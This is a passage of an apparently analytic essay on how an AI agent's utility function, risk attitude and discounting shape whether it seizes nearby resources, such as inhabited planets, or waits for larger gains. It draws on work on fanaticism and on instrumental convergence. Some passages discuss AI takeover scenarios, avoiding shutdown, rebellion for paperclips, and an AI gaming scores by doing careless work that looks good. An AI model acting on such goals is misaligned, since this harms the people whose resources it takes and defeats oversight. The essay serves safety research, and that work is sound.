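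A deadline works better, because if an agent's goal is to have ten paperclips at noon today, nothing it does this afternoon can help, and this morning it can seize only what is close by. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, makes the related point that short horizons and easily met goals make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable than working on the task itself. A deadline offers less protection if the goal repeats. An agent that wants ten paperclips every year could lose future years' paperclips by starting a fight, but it also has a reason to protect them from anyone who might stop it.

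Limited-impact goals are meant to rule out side effects. One of the reading group's members suggested telling an AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. He argued that if the AI could not understand this condition, it could not understand the instruction about paperclips either. That seems right, but the designers still have to decide what counts as a disturbance and make the agent care about the condition. Every action changes the world somewhat, so a strict condition would forbid making paperclips, while a loose one would allow a good deal of harm. An agent that had to be certain of leaving the world undisturbed could also collect resources to check that it had. Other members proposed fixed limits on energy, computing cycles and territory, or a goal that the agent fully meets once it is about 90 per cent certain of success.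 The limits on energy and territory address the problem most directly, because they restrict the resources themselves.

### Mixed goals

Real agents may want several things, some of which they can soon have in full. Suppose that an agent's utility has one exponential part and one linear part:

u(R) = 1 − e^(−R/k) + bR

Let k be a tenth of an Earth and b be one billionth per Earth, so that the first Earth adds one billionth as much utility through the linear part as through the exponential part. The agent again chooses between one Earth for certain and a chance of more.

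| Size of the prize, in Earths | Chance required | Part that governs the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.995% | Exponential |
| 1 million | 99.9% | Exponential |
| 1 billion | 50% | Both equally |
| 1 trillion | 0.1% | Linear |
| 10²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁸ | Linear |

The balance shifts at a prize of about 1/b, where the linear part would add as much utility as the exponential part ever could. The agent looks content with what it has when offered smaller prizes, but it will risk the Earth for a very small chance at a much larger one. For the exponential part to determine a choice about the whole affectable universe, b would have to be well below 10⁻²⁷ per Earth. It is hard to see how anyone could detect such a small linear part by watching an agent choose between small amounts.

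For the largest gamble, the exponential part still raises the required chance of winning from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻¹⁸, because losing would leave the agent without the modest amount it badly wants. If the agent had three more Earths safely in reserve, that want would already be met. The other part would then determine the choice, and the agent would stake the fourth Earth for one chance in 10²⁷.

Whether that is good news depends on what the other part wants. Forethought warns against relying on an AI's desire for "points", a score that its developers control, because the AI might also value paperclips in a roughly linear way and rebel to get more of them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* focuses mainly on an AI that largely wants to help but also craves good scores, and so does careless work that looks better than it is. If its developers satisfied that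 craving using few resources, the AI might work mainly from its wish to help.

Designers could try to prevent such a change of control by giving the easily satisfied part absolute priority, so that the linear part only breaks ties. Such an agent would violate the continuity axiom, because no chance of gaining galaxies, however high, could make up for the slightest extra risk to its first goal. The linear part might never have any influence, since the agent could nearly always make its first goal slightly more secure. But the agent would use any amount of resources for even the smallest gain in security, so it would build defences more persistently than any other agent.

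## Small chances of very large gains

An agent with linear utility would stake the Earth on a one in 10²⁷ chance of gaining the affectable universe, even if it had no other chance of gaining the universe. It would almost certainly end up with nothing. A series of ordinary bets can lead it to the same result.

### Repeated bets

Suppose an agent can bet any share of its resources at even money and has a 60 per cent chance of winning each bet. If its utility is linear in resources, it stakes everything in every round. After ten rounds its expected holdings are 6.2 times what it started with, but it has only a 0.6 per cent chance of having won every bet and holding 1,024 times its starting amount, and a 99.4 per cent chance of having nothing.

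Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked what share a gambler should stake to make money grow fastest in the long run. Staking a share f multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Over a long series about 60 per cent of the bets win, so the growth rate per round is

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20 per cent, and the money then typically grows by about 2 per cent a round. Kelly showed that someone who always stakes this share will, with probability one, eventually overtake anyone who always stakes a different share, and stay ahead. Staking less only slows the growth, but *Optimal Gambling Systems* describes a critical share above which a gambler's fortune almost surely shrinks towards zero, even though every bet is favourable. In this game that share is about 39 per cent.

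The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that Kelly's share is not right for everybody. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (reprinted in 2011), he accepts that Kelly's gambler is virtually certain to end up richer after a long series, but it does not follow that Kelly's share maximises expected utility over any finite number of rounds. An agent may care more than Kelly's gambler about the rare runs that would have made it far richer, or about those in which it loses most of what it had. For each utility function below, the best share is the same in every round, however many rounds there are. Holdings are multiples of the starting amount.

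| Utility of final holdings x | Best share to stake | Average holdings after ten rounds | Median holdings after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 100% | 6.19 | 0 |
| Square root of x | 38% | 2.10 | 1.01 |
| Logarithm of x | 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| Bounded: a ceiling minus 1/x | 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 |

Only the logarithmic agent bets as Kelly recommends. Samuelson adds that if utility is bounded and also finite at zero, the best share of wealth to stake varies, and is usually larger when the agent is poor than when it is rich. For example, an agent with exponential utility and k = 10 Earths would stake about two Earths a round whether it had five Earths or five million.

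Kelly had already conceded part of this. He wrote that if the game stopped after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune compared with being broke. He also imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should take the bet with the highest average return.

In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) grants that Samuelson was right in theory but defends Kelly betting in practice. He reports a simulation with 1,000 runs of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14 per cent. With Kelly's stakes, the median run ended with 17 times the starting money, but the worst run lost 98 per cent of it. Halving the stakes cut the chance of losing at least half the money from 8.4 per cent to 1 per cent.

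An agent whose utility is linear in planets can go broke without having miscalculated. It accepted a 99.4 per cent chance of ruin because it valued 1,024 planets 1,024 times as much as one. Following Kelly's rule would protect it, but only because it would then be acting on a different utility function. If the agent has only one chance at the galaxies, Kelly's reason for caution does not apply, because there are no winnings to reinvest.

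### Fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any sure good, a chance of a large enough good is better, however small the chance. An expected-utility maximiser is fanatical about resources exactly when their utility has no upper limit. If the sure good has utility u and the chance is ε, any prize with a utility above u/ε is enough.

Wilkinson's main example is a donor with $2,000, who could buy bednets that are certain to save one person from malaria or fund research into positronium, a form of matter that might one day be used to run an endless number of happy minds. Even if the research has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of succeeding, its expected value is higher. Most people recoil from choosing the research, but Wilkinson gives their reaction little weight, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, many considered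 an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk at all.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show how a series of attractive trades can also lead to a tiny chance of an enormous gain. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by a thousandth. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years of life that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

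Someone who makes every swap is reckless, which means nearly the same as fanatical. Someone who refuses at some point is timid, because they hold that no increase in the prize can make up for a very slightly lower chance of getting it. The only other option is to give up transitivity and say that every ticket is better than the one before, yet the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas find all three options hard to accept.

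### The case against timidity

Wilkinson's simplest argument has the same structure. It relies on transitivity and Minimal Trade-Offs, the premise that a large enough increase in a prize can always compensate for some fixed small proportional cut in its probability. Wilkinson admits that many people would rather reject this premise than accept fanaticism.

Beckstead and Thomas offer a reason to accept small chances of very large gains. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. A modified machine would save 10,000 people in 99 per cent of the cases where the first one works, and 999 in the other 1 per cent. That seems clearly better. A further change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, which again seems better. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who approved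 of each change has accepted a slightly lower chance of success in return for a larger prize.

Wilkinson's next premise is Scale Independence: if one gamble is at least as good as another, it stays so when we multiply every payoff in both by the same number. Suppose no prize at odds of one in a million is better than a sure planet. If some prize at those odds is still better than a sure thousandth of a planet, then multiplying every payoff by a thousand changes the ranking, which violates Scale Independence. If instead no prize at those odds is better than even a sure speck of dust, then between one in a million and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a speck at the higher one.

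Wilkinson considers both results absurd, but allows that people can rationally violate Scale Independence for dollars or apples, which are only means to other things. The premise concerns value itself, so it is a serious problem for someone who thinks every extra happy life adds equally to the value of the world. A machine that can achieve all its goals with ten planets has no reason to accept Scale Independence for planets.

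The remaining arguments concern things the agent cannot affect. Background Independence is the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome should not change which gamble is better. Without it, a choice today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson then adds Stochastic Dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of total value and more likely to reach some.

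Together these are a problem for anyone who rejects fanaticism and is unsure about Egypt. If their uncertainty is spread widely enough, adding a modest good for certain barely raises the chance that the world's total value reaches any given level. Adding a tiny chance of an enormous prize can raise that chance more, at every level. The gamble is then better by Stochastic Dominance, even for someone who would turn it down if they knew what had happened in Egypt.

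Wilkinson develops the point with the example of a scholar who could find out exactly how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. Whatever the answer, the scholar would judge the long shot no better than the sure good, but before doing the research, the scholar must prefer the long shot. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) uses Stochastic Dominance to separate ordinary gambles from the most extreme ones. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that our actual uncertainty about life on other planets is wide enough to settle many gambles with odds of one in a billion or better.

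This argument is weaker against a paperclip maximiser, because it requires uncertainty about a quantity with no lower limit, and the number of paperclips in the ancient world cannot have been less than zero. Taking the sure planet therefore guarantees a minimum number of paperclips that the long shot does not, and neither option dominates the other. An agent with exponential utility even satisfies Background Independence, because its choices do not depend on what it already has.

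Beckstead and Thomas give a version that still applies to that agent. Suppose k is 10 Earths, and there is an even chance that a galaxy the agent can never reach already contains a thousand Earths' worth of paperclips. The agent must choose between two gambles. The first gives it the whole affectable universe if the galaxy is full. The second gives it one chance in 10⁴⁰ of a thousand Earths, but only if the galaxy is empty. The agent chooses the second, because if the galaxy is full, its utility is already so close to the ceiling that more paperclips add almost nothing. This would be a strange way to treat human lives, but it follows from the goal of a machine that only wants a modest number of paperclips to exist somewhere.

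### St Petersburg and Pascal's mugger

Unbounded utility has its own problems. In the St Petersburg game, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. A paperclip maximiser with linear utility would give up any number of planets for a ticket to play, even though it would have a 1/2 chance of winning only 2 units.

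Infinite totals also make comparisons difficult. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) explains that the standard calculation gives a ticket the same value as a 50% chance of a ticket. The paper proposes a system of infinite numbers that distinguishes the two but violates the continuity axiom. Beckstead and Thomas describe a deeper problem with two independent tickets. Before learning either outcome, an agent cannot say that one ticket is better, but after learning what one yielded, it would always prefer the other.

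They prove that every reckless theory faces a similar difficulty, whether or not it uses expected utility. This difficulty also resembles the fault Wilkinson finds in the scholar, whose verdict will change whatever the research uncovers. The objection to the scholar therefore does not clearly favour the fanatic. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines the arguments from Egypt and the Indus Valley, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the Egyptian argument against Russell's objections.

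In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks the agent for its planet and promises a vast number of planets in return, but offers no evidence. If the agent thinks there is one chance in 10⁴⁰ that the promise is true, promising more than 10⁴⁰ planets makes the expected gain exceed the loss. If the agent becomes more sceptical, the stranger can name a larger number, and this works unless the agent's doubts grow at least as fast as the promises. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) credits the name to Yudkowsky and describes the general problem as one of many hypotheses with tiny probabilities and extreme stakes.

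An agent can have this problem even without a mugger. Suppose it gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could express, and more to those with shorter programs. A very short program can specify an enormous number, so utilities can grow faster than probabilities shrink. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, with such probabilities, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge only if the function is bounded.

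De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, reaches a similar result for an agent whose utility depends on what it perceives. If its utility function is unbounded and computable, the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies. He suggests several repairs, such as considering fewer hypotheses or making utility depend on something other than perceptions, but thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest. A paperclip maximiser cares about paperclips rather than perceptions, so the theorem does not directly cover it, but its expected utilities might not converge either.

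### Three ways out

An agent can avoid fanaticism by having bounded utility, by ignoring very small probabilities, or by adopting an extreme form of the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory. The table applies each approach to the Earth and the affectable universe. In the middle column, the agent has no chance of the galaxies unless it risks the Earth. In the last column, it already has an even chance, and giving up the Earth would improve that chance.

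| How the agent chooses | Chance required if it has none otherwise | Rise required from an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear expected utility | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻²⁷ |
| Exponential utility, k = 10 Earths | 9.5% | 4.8 percentage points |
| Linear, ignoring outcomes less likely than one in a million | One in a million | 10⁻²⁷ |
| Buchak's theory, linear utility, squared probabilities | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻²⁷ |

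All three rules make the agent more careful about risking the Earth for a small chance of gaining the galaxies. Only bounded utility also makes it more careful when it already has a good chance of gaining them, which is the more likely position for a powerful AI.

One objection to bounded utility is that it encourages long shots of a different kind. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that the past was secretly horrible. If the past was as good as it seems, the world is already near the utility ceiling, and helping everyone alive adds almost no utility. It might then be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the past was horrible. Bostrom's agent, which keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, behaves similarly. The reply is that the ceiling also limits how much the agent can gain by acting on such doubts, so even a small loss or danger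 can be enough to stop it.

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring small probabilities in 1714. The philosopher Bradley Monton has revived the idea, arguing partly that people live only once and will never face enough long shots for the average to matter. Wilkinson replies that this may be sensible for someone planning their own life, but not for moral choices, which many people make repeatedly. A machine with a single chance at a single universe is closer to Monton's case.

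The main objection is that the rule depends on how finely the agent describes outcomes. A 50 per cent chance of a galaxy can also be described as a vast number of tiny chances of that galaxy with its stars in slightly different places, and the rule would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair in which the agent sets aside the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, up to a fixed total probability, and uses them only to break ties. This removes the dependence on description, but the agent's valuations still change abruptly at the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, the agent values a chance just below it of gaining every galaxy less than a chance just above it of gaining one pebble.

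Neither version changes the last column, because an even chance of gaining the galaxies is not a small one. If the agent instead ignored any difference in probability smaller than one in a million, it would keep the Earth. But if it also ignored every one-in-a-million risk, a million such risks would give it a 63 per cent chance of disaster. So it would have to add up the risks over its whole plan before deciding what to ignore.

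Buchak's theory changes the weight of probabilities instead of the shape of utility. If an agent gets F with probability p and otherwise nothing, the gamble is worth

r(p) × u(F)

where r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) is p², an even chance counts for only a quarter. This departs from expected utility proper, since such an agent can violate the independence axiom. It could explain Stefánsson's person who values money linearly but dislikes gambling.

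Beckstead and Thomas object that the theory does not prevent fanaticism. Unless utility is bounded, a large enough prize can make up for any r(p) above zero, however small. An agent that squares probabilities would stake the Earth on a one-in-a-million chance of anything over a trillion Earths. One reply, which Wilkinson notes, is to set r to zero for some probabilities above zero. This avoids fanaticism only by ignoring small probabilities, which raises the same problem of where to put the threshold.

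The squared rule also gives more weight to an increase in the chance of success when that chance is already high. Raising it from 98 to 99 per cent adds almost two percentage points of weight, while raising it from zero to 1 per cent adds a hundredth of a point. An agent that dislikes risk in Buchak's sense and is already likely to succeed may therefore be more willing than a linear maximiser to give up the Earth for a slightly higher chance of success.

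*Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes Tarsney's later proposal, permissivism, which lies between accepting fanaticism and rejecting it. On this view, a person's preferences may be incomplete, and so neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. An AI with such preferences might have no settled preference between taking the Earth and taking a tiny chance of getting the galaxies. This would make its behaviour harder to predict, though not necessarily more dangerous.

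### Whether physics caps the prize

Most of these paradoxes would hardly arise if an agent could never have more than the affectable universe. A linear agent would never stake the Earth on odds below 10⁻²⁷, because no prize would be large enough. If the devil multiplied the agent's holdings by ten at each swap, he would run out of matter after 27 swaps, and the agent would still have a 97 per cent chance of collecting. A St Petersburg ticket that paid in planets would be worth only about 91 Earths, because the prizes would stop doubling after the 89th.

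But the agent cannot be certain of the cap. If dark energy weakens enough, there is no limit on the number of galaxies the agent could reach. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that a civilisation could do an infinite amount of computing with finite energy by hibernating at intervals, provided the universe had the right structure. Wilkinson cites Sandberg's view that ours probably does not, but points out that the argument for fanaticism requires only that it might.

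A very unlikely gain can dominate the calculation even if it is finite. Suppose an agent thinks there is one chance in a trillion that unknown physics would give it 10⁴⁰ Earths' worth of resources. That possibility adds 10²⁸ Earths to its expected holdings, ten times as much as all the matter it knows it could reach. It would then give up the Earth and the known galaxies for a better chance at the unknown physics. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* discusses a milder case, whether research on alternatives to quantum theory is worth supporting. It argues that credences a thousand times lower than its own would still justify the research, unless Pascal's mugging is a reason to scale the stakes down drastically.

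Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff for certain. They imagine descendants of ours who are nearly sure that infinite payoffs are impossible and must choose between building a utopia and researching ways to achieve an infinite payoff. If these people are reckless, they will probably spend almost everything on the research, even as they become more certain that it will fail. A paperclip maximiser in their position might likewise put its resources into research and never make a paperclip.

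Such an agent might behave for a long time much like one that had never considered exotic physics. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the best way to pursue an infinite payoff may be to survive and flourish first, since a larger and more advanced civilisation is more likely to find one. By the same reasoning, a machine would need energy, matter and computers before it could do much about unknown physics. It would still have hardly any reason to keep the Earth as raw material.

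Uncertainty about goals can bring the problem back in the same way. Beckstead and Thomas show that if someone is unsure which theory of value is right, and weighs the theories as expected utility theory recommends, their preferences will be reckless if even one of the theories is. A machine that was nearly certain it should want only ten planets, but gave a little weight to wanting as many as possible, would behave like the agent with mixed goals. A bound on the whole utility function would prevent this. If k is 10 Earths and no other goal has any weight, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a gain, however large, is worth at most a trillionth of the agent's utility range, and the agent would not risk even a thousandth of the Earth for it.

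## What the trade does to the case for instrumental convergence

If we know an agent's goal, we can work out how it should trade local resources against future acquisition. Much of the concern about AI rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which is meant for cases where nobody knows the goal. If machines with almost any goal would seek more resources, a machine could threaten people without being hostile to them, because they live among things it could use. But an agent that seeks as many resources as possible may do best to leave some of those things alone.

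### Four claims

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to protect themselves, to keep their utility functions unchanged, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form, which is that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people have no urge to file tax returns even though doing so helps most of them get what they want.

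In arguments about AI, the thesis often stands for four separate claims:

- More resources would be useful for most goals.
- Agents with most goals will therefore want more resources.
- They will take resources whenever they can.
- They will take the nearest ones first.

Bostrom's wording covers the first two. The others tend to come from the examples, such as Marvin Minsky's machine that turns the Earth into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

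An agent may not pursue resources even if they would be useful to it. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that becoming a billionaire would help many people achieve their ends, but few of them try, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. An agent that only wants to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would be late if it stopped to gather resources on the way. The trade between present and future adds another drawback, because taking resources now can leave the agent with fewer later, as when taking a planet reduces its chance of getting the galaxies.

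### When an indifferent agent strips a region

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) worked out when an agent would take resources from a place it does not care about. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. The resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources, preserve them or produce more. When it stops, its utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states. It is indifferent to a region if all of that region's possible states have the same utility.

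They define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that produces new resources and has no permanent cost. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually repay the energy that went into them. The plan is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it borrows only resources that those plans leave free. Three results follow:

- If a cheap lunch in a region is compatible with one of the agent's best overall plans, then at least one best plan takes resources from that region.
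- If the resources from that cheap lunch would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.
- If the agent does care about the region, every best plan still takes resources from it when the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the region's state could matter to the agent.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" gives the example of a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to get a unit of energy, which ruins that bit for good, or spend a unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there are two regions of four bits, and it cares only about one, which contains four 0s. If it burns the other region, it gets enough energy to turn all four 0s into 1s. If it spares the other region, it must burn two of its own bits to flip the remaining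 two, and gets half the utility.

The theorems guarantee less than this example suggests. Any action that yields new resources satisfies them, including removing a tonne of rock from a planet or trading with its inhabitants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the agent to trade only while trade yields more than force. The theorems also don't imply that the agent takes the nearest resources first. Only the final state affects its utility, so the agent can strip a region early or late, as long as it has the region's energy when it needs it.

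The model also leaves out the risk that matters most here, which is that people in a stripped region might sabotage a launch somewhere else. In the model, an action in one region cannot damage what the agent holds in another, and nothing happens by chance. Suppose we add a chance q that burning the second region leads its owners to destroy everything the agent has. Burning it is then worth 4(1 − q) and sparing it is worth 2, so the agent burns it if q is below 50 per cent. Now suppose the agent cares about 250 regions of four 0s instead of one. It can make 500 1s without the extra region and 502 with it, so it burns the region only if q is below 0.4 per cent. The threshold is lower because the extra region still adds only two 1s, while the agent now risks losing the 500 it could make without it.

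This affects Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent could collect sunlight in the asteroid belt and strip the Earth as well. It would hold back only if stripping the Earth took more resources than it yielded, which they find implausible, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. They are right that abundance elsewhere is no reason to hold back if the agent can have both. But if taking the nearby resources endangers the distant ones, abundance makes the agent more cautious, because the agent has more to lose.

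### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied a more general question: which actions are best for most goals? They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. The discount factor γ is again the weight it gives to a reward one step later. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it in a state s by

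POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over where it starts. The average is over possible reward functions, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to another state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

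One way to find what holds for "most" reward functions is to take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose the options after turning right include a copy of all the options after turning left. Then each shuffled version that makes turning left better has a counterpart that makes turning right better, so turning right is better in at least as many versions. This result holds for any discount factor, but few environments are symmetrical enough for it to apply.

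A second theorem covers many more environments but applies only to agents that maximise average reward over an endless future (γ = 1). These agents tend to end up in the larger set of lasting states. Shutdown is a single lasting state with no way out, so they tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, staying alive is better than running straight into a ghost under most reward functions, even though most of these functions have nothing to do with the game's score.

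A simple case shows how much the discount factor matters. Suppose turning left leads to one lasting state, while turning right leads to a junction from which the agent can go on to any of n lasting states. If all the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that right is better is

(1 − γ)/2 + γ × n/(n + 1)

With 99 lasting states beyond the junction, the chance that the agent goes there is 99 per cent when γ is 1, about 75 per cent when γ is 0.5, and 50 per cent when γ is 0. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward, and the junction's own reward is as random as any other. Distance has a similar effect. If the 99 states lie 1,000 steps away and the agent discounts at 1 per cent a step, the chance is almost exactly 50 per cent. An impatient agent therefore has hardly any convergent interest in options it can reach only in the distant future.

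Using resources can also close off options. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies in a room with a vase would tend not to break it immediately, because breaking it leaves fewer options. Similarly, an agent that leaves a planet alone can still dismantle it later, but could not easily put it back together. A preference for open options can therefore be a reason to delay using local resources. The same preference favours using them at once if doing so opens more options than it closes, as dismantling Mercury for solar collectors probably would.

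Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Their theorems do not show this, and they acknowledge that they do not yet have a formal account of when seeking power disempowers others. They also describe an environment in which moving towards greater power is a detour for most reward functions.

### Agents with random goals

Gallow tests the thesis on a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. A desire function assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. Before we learn anything about Sia, each number has the same expected value, is as likely to fall above that value as below it, and is independent of the others. In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is taking a planet and the other is leaving it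 alone.

Gallow does find some biases. If Sia has three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The expected utility of an uncertain option is an average over many outcomes, so it tends to fall near the middle, and a predictable option is more likely to be the best or the worst. This slightly favours taking a planet for certain over gambling on a thousand others.

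When Sia faces a series of choices, she tends to prefer actions that could lead to more choices. Suppose she sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, there is only one chance in ten that she likes the first one best, so she will probably wait. The same tendency can lead her to choose danger over safety. If she can either end the game safely or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives, she will probably play.

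In many simple cases Sia is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better technology or more resources, and concludes that the biases Sia does have at best weakly support the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

The result for one-off choices is seriously limited, because resources are useful for what an agent can do with them later, and a one-off choice has no later step. Any two complete plans may be equally likely to appeal to a random agent even if almost every plan that any agent would choose begins with acquiring the same tool. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, similarly object that realistic cases involve sequences of decisions, and that what Gallow says about sequences does not contradict the instrumental convergence thesis. Gallow has challenged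 critics of this way of assigning probabilities to desires to propose a better one. That is a fair request. Because training does not pick goals at random, a good answer would need evidence about the goals it tends to produce.

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes weaker assumptions about random goals and reaches a more favourable result. It compares positions by the probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent could bring about from each. If one position offers every distribution that another does and some others too, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If it offers more in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept some small risk of a worse outcome to reach it.

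Few real choices are this clear, because most options close off something that the others leave open. For example, the paperclip agent can take the planet now and be certain of some paperclips, or hold back for a better chance of a vast number, but it can't have both the certainty and the better chance.

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose unless we know more about their goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In a second, it can raise the chance of any one to 25 per cent, again leaving the other nine equally likely. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied, to the second, where its chance is 92 per cent. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers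 the second, where its chance is 25 per cent rather than 11. Similarly, an agent that needs little may want to secure the planet, while one that wants as much as possible may want better odds on the galaxies.

Tarsney's results are more useful for predicting an agent that could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive to an agent with nearly any goal, unless the agent already expects to do very well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. In a world of many powerful agents, where none can hope for that much control, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what any of them will do. Even an agent that could gain near-absolute power would have a reason to leave a small resource alone if taking it lowered the chance of gaining that power.

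Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the informal defences of the thesis and the theorems, especially those of Turner and colleagues, and argues that none of them supports a version strong enough for the argument that power-seeking AI is a serious existential risk. That seems right about the theorems on their own, since they show what tends to be best in a model, while the argument needs to show what a real machine would do to people. The risk could still be serious, because evidence about a particular machine's goals and opportunities could help show how it would behave.

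### Extreme and moderate accumulation

Critics also disagree about how much an agent would want. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an action helps a goal only in comparison with some other action. For example, a man called Brett is more likely to achieve almost any goal by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This gives his neighbours reason to worry only if he has no other options.

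Sharadin applies the same test to resources. Acquiring an extreme amount rather than none would help with almost any goal, but an agent will rarely face that choice, and people could prevent the choice from arising by giving every machine a basic income. Acquiring an extreme amount rather than a moderate one would be more worrying, but there are many goals it does not help with. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million.

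Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that developers have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals. A goal like maximising pleasure has no limit in space or time, unlike having fun tonight. Extreme amounts of resources would serve many such goals better than moderate amounts. They add that a sufficiently superior AI could take power without giving up much. Even if it had more direct ways to reach its goal, it might seek power as well, just as people who know that water is essential to survival also look after their health in other ways.

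The stick of gum is a good counterexample to a claim about nearly all goals, but we can infer little from it about the goals that companies will give to expensive machines. Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips also shows that a modest goal can give an agent some reason to seek extra security. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore seem to have the stronger argument about how much an agent would ultimately want if its goal is open-ended, and Sharadin seems to have the stronger argument for many other goals.

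But an agent can want an extreme amount in the end without taking a particular planet now. The suggestion that a capable agent can do several things at once holds only if those things do not interfere with each other. If seizing the planet would endanger a much larger gain, the agent with the most open-ended goal has the most to lose by seizing it.

### When a patient agent waits

Suppose the paperclip agent can take an inhabited planet now or in ten years. A thousand more planets lie a thousand years away, and the agent has a 50 per cent chance of getting them if it waits. Attacking now lowers that chance by c, because the inhabitants may damage its launch site. In ten years its probes will be beyond the inhabitants' reach, so taking the planet then won't affect the chance. Each planet is worth one unit of utility when the agent gets it.

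Let L be the nearby planet, F the thousand others and p the 50 per cent chance. Let w(t) be the weight that the agent gives to utility t years away, which is 1/(1 + d)^t at a discount rate of d. The two branches of the decision tree are worth:

Take the planet now: L + (p − c) × F × w(1,000)

Wait, then take it: L × w(10) + p × F × w(1,000)

The agent waits if

c > (L/F) × (1 − w(10))/w(1,000)

If the agent waits ten years for the planet, it loses only the value lost through the delay, so it needs much less reason to wait than to give up the planet for good. The table shows the smallest c that would justify each choice.

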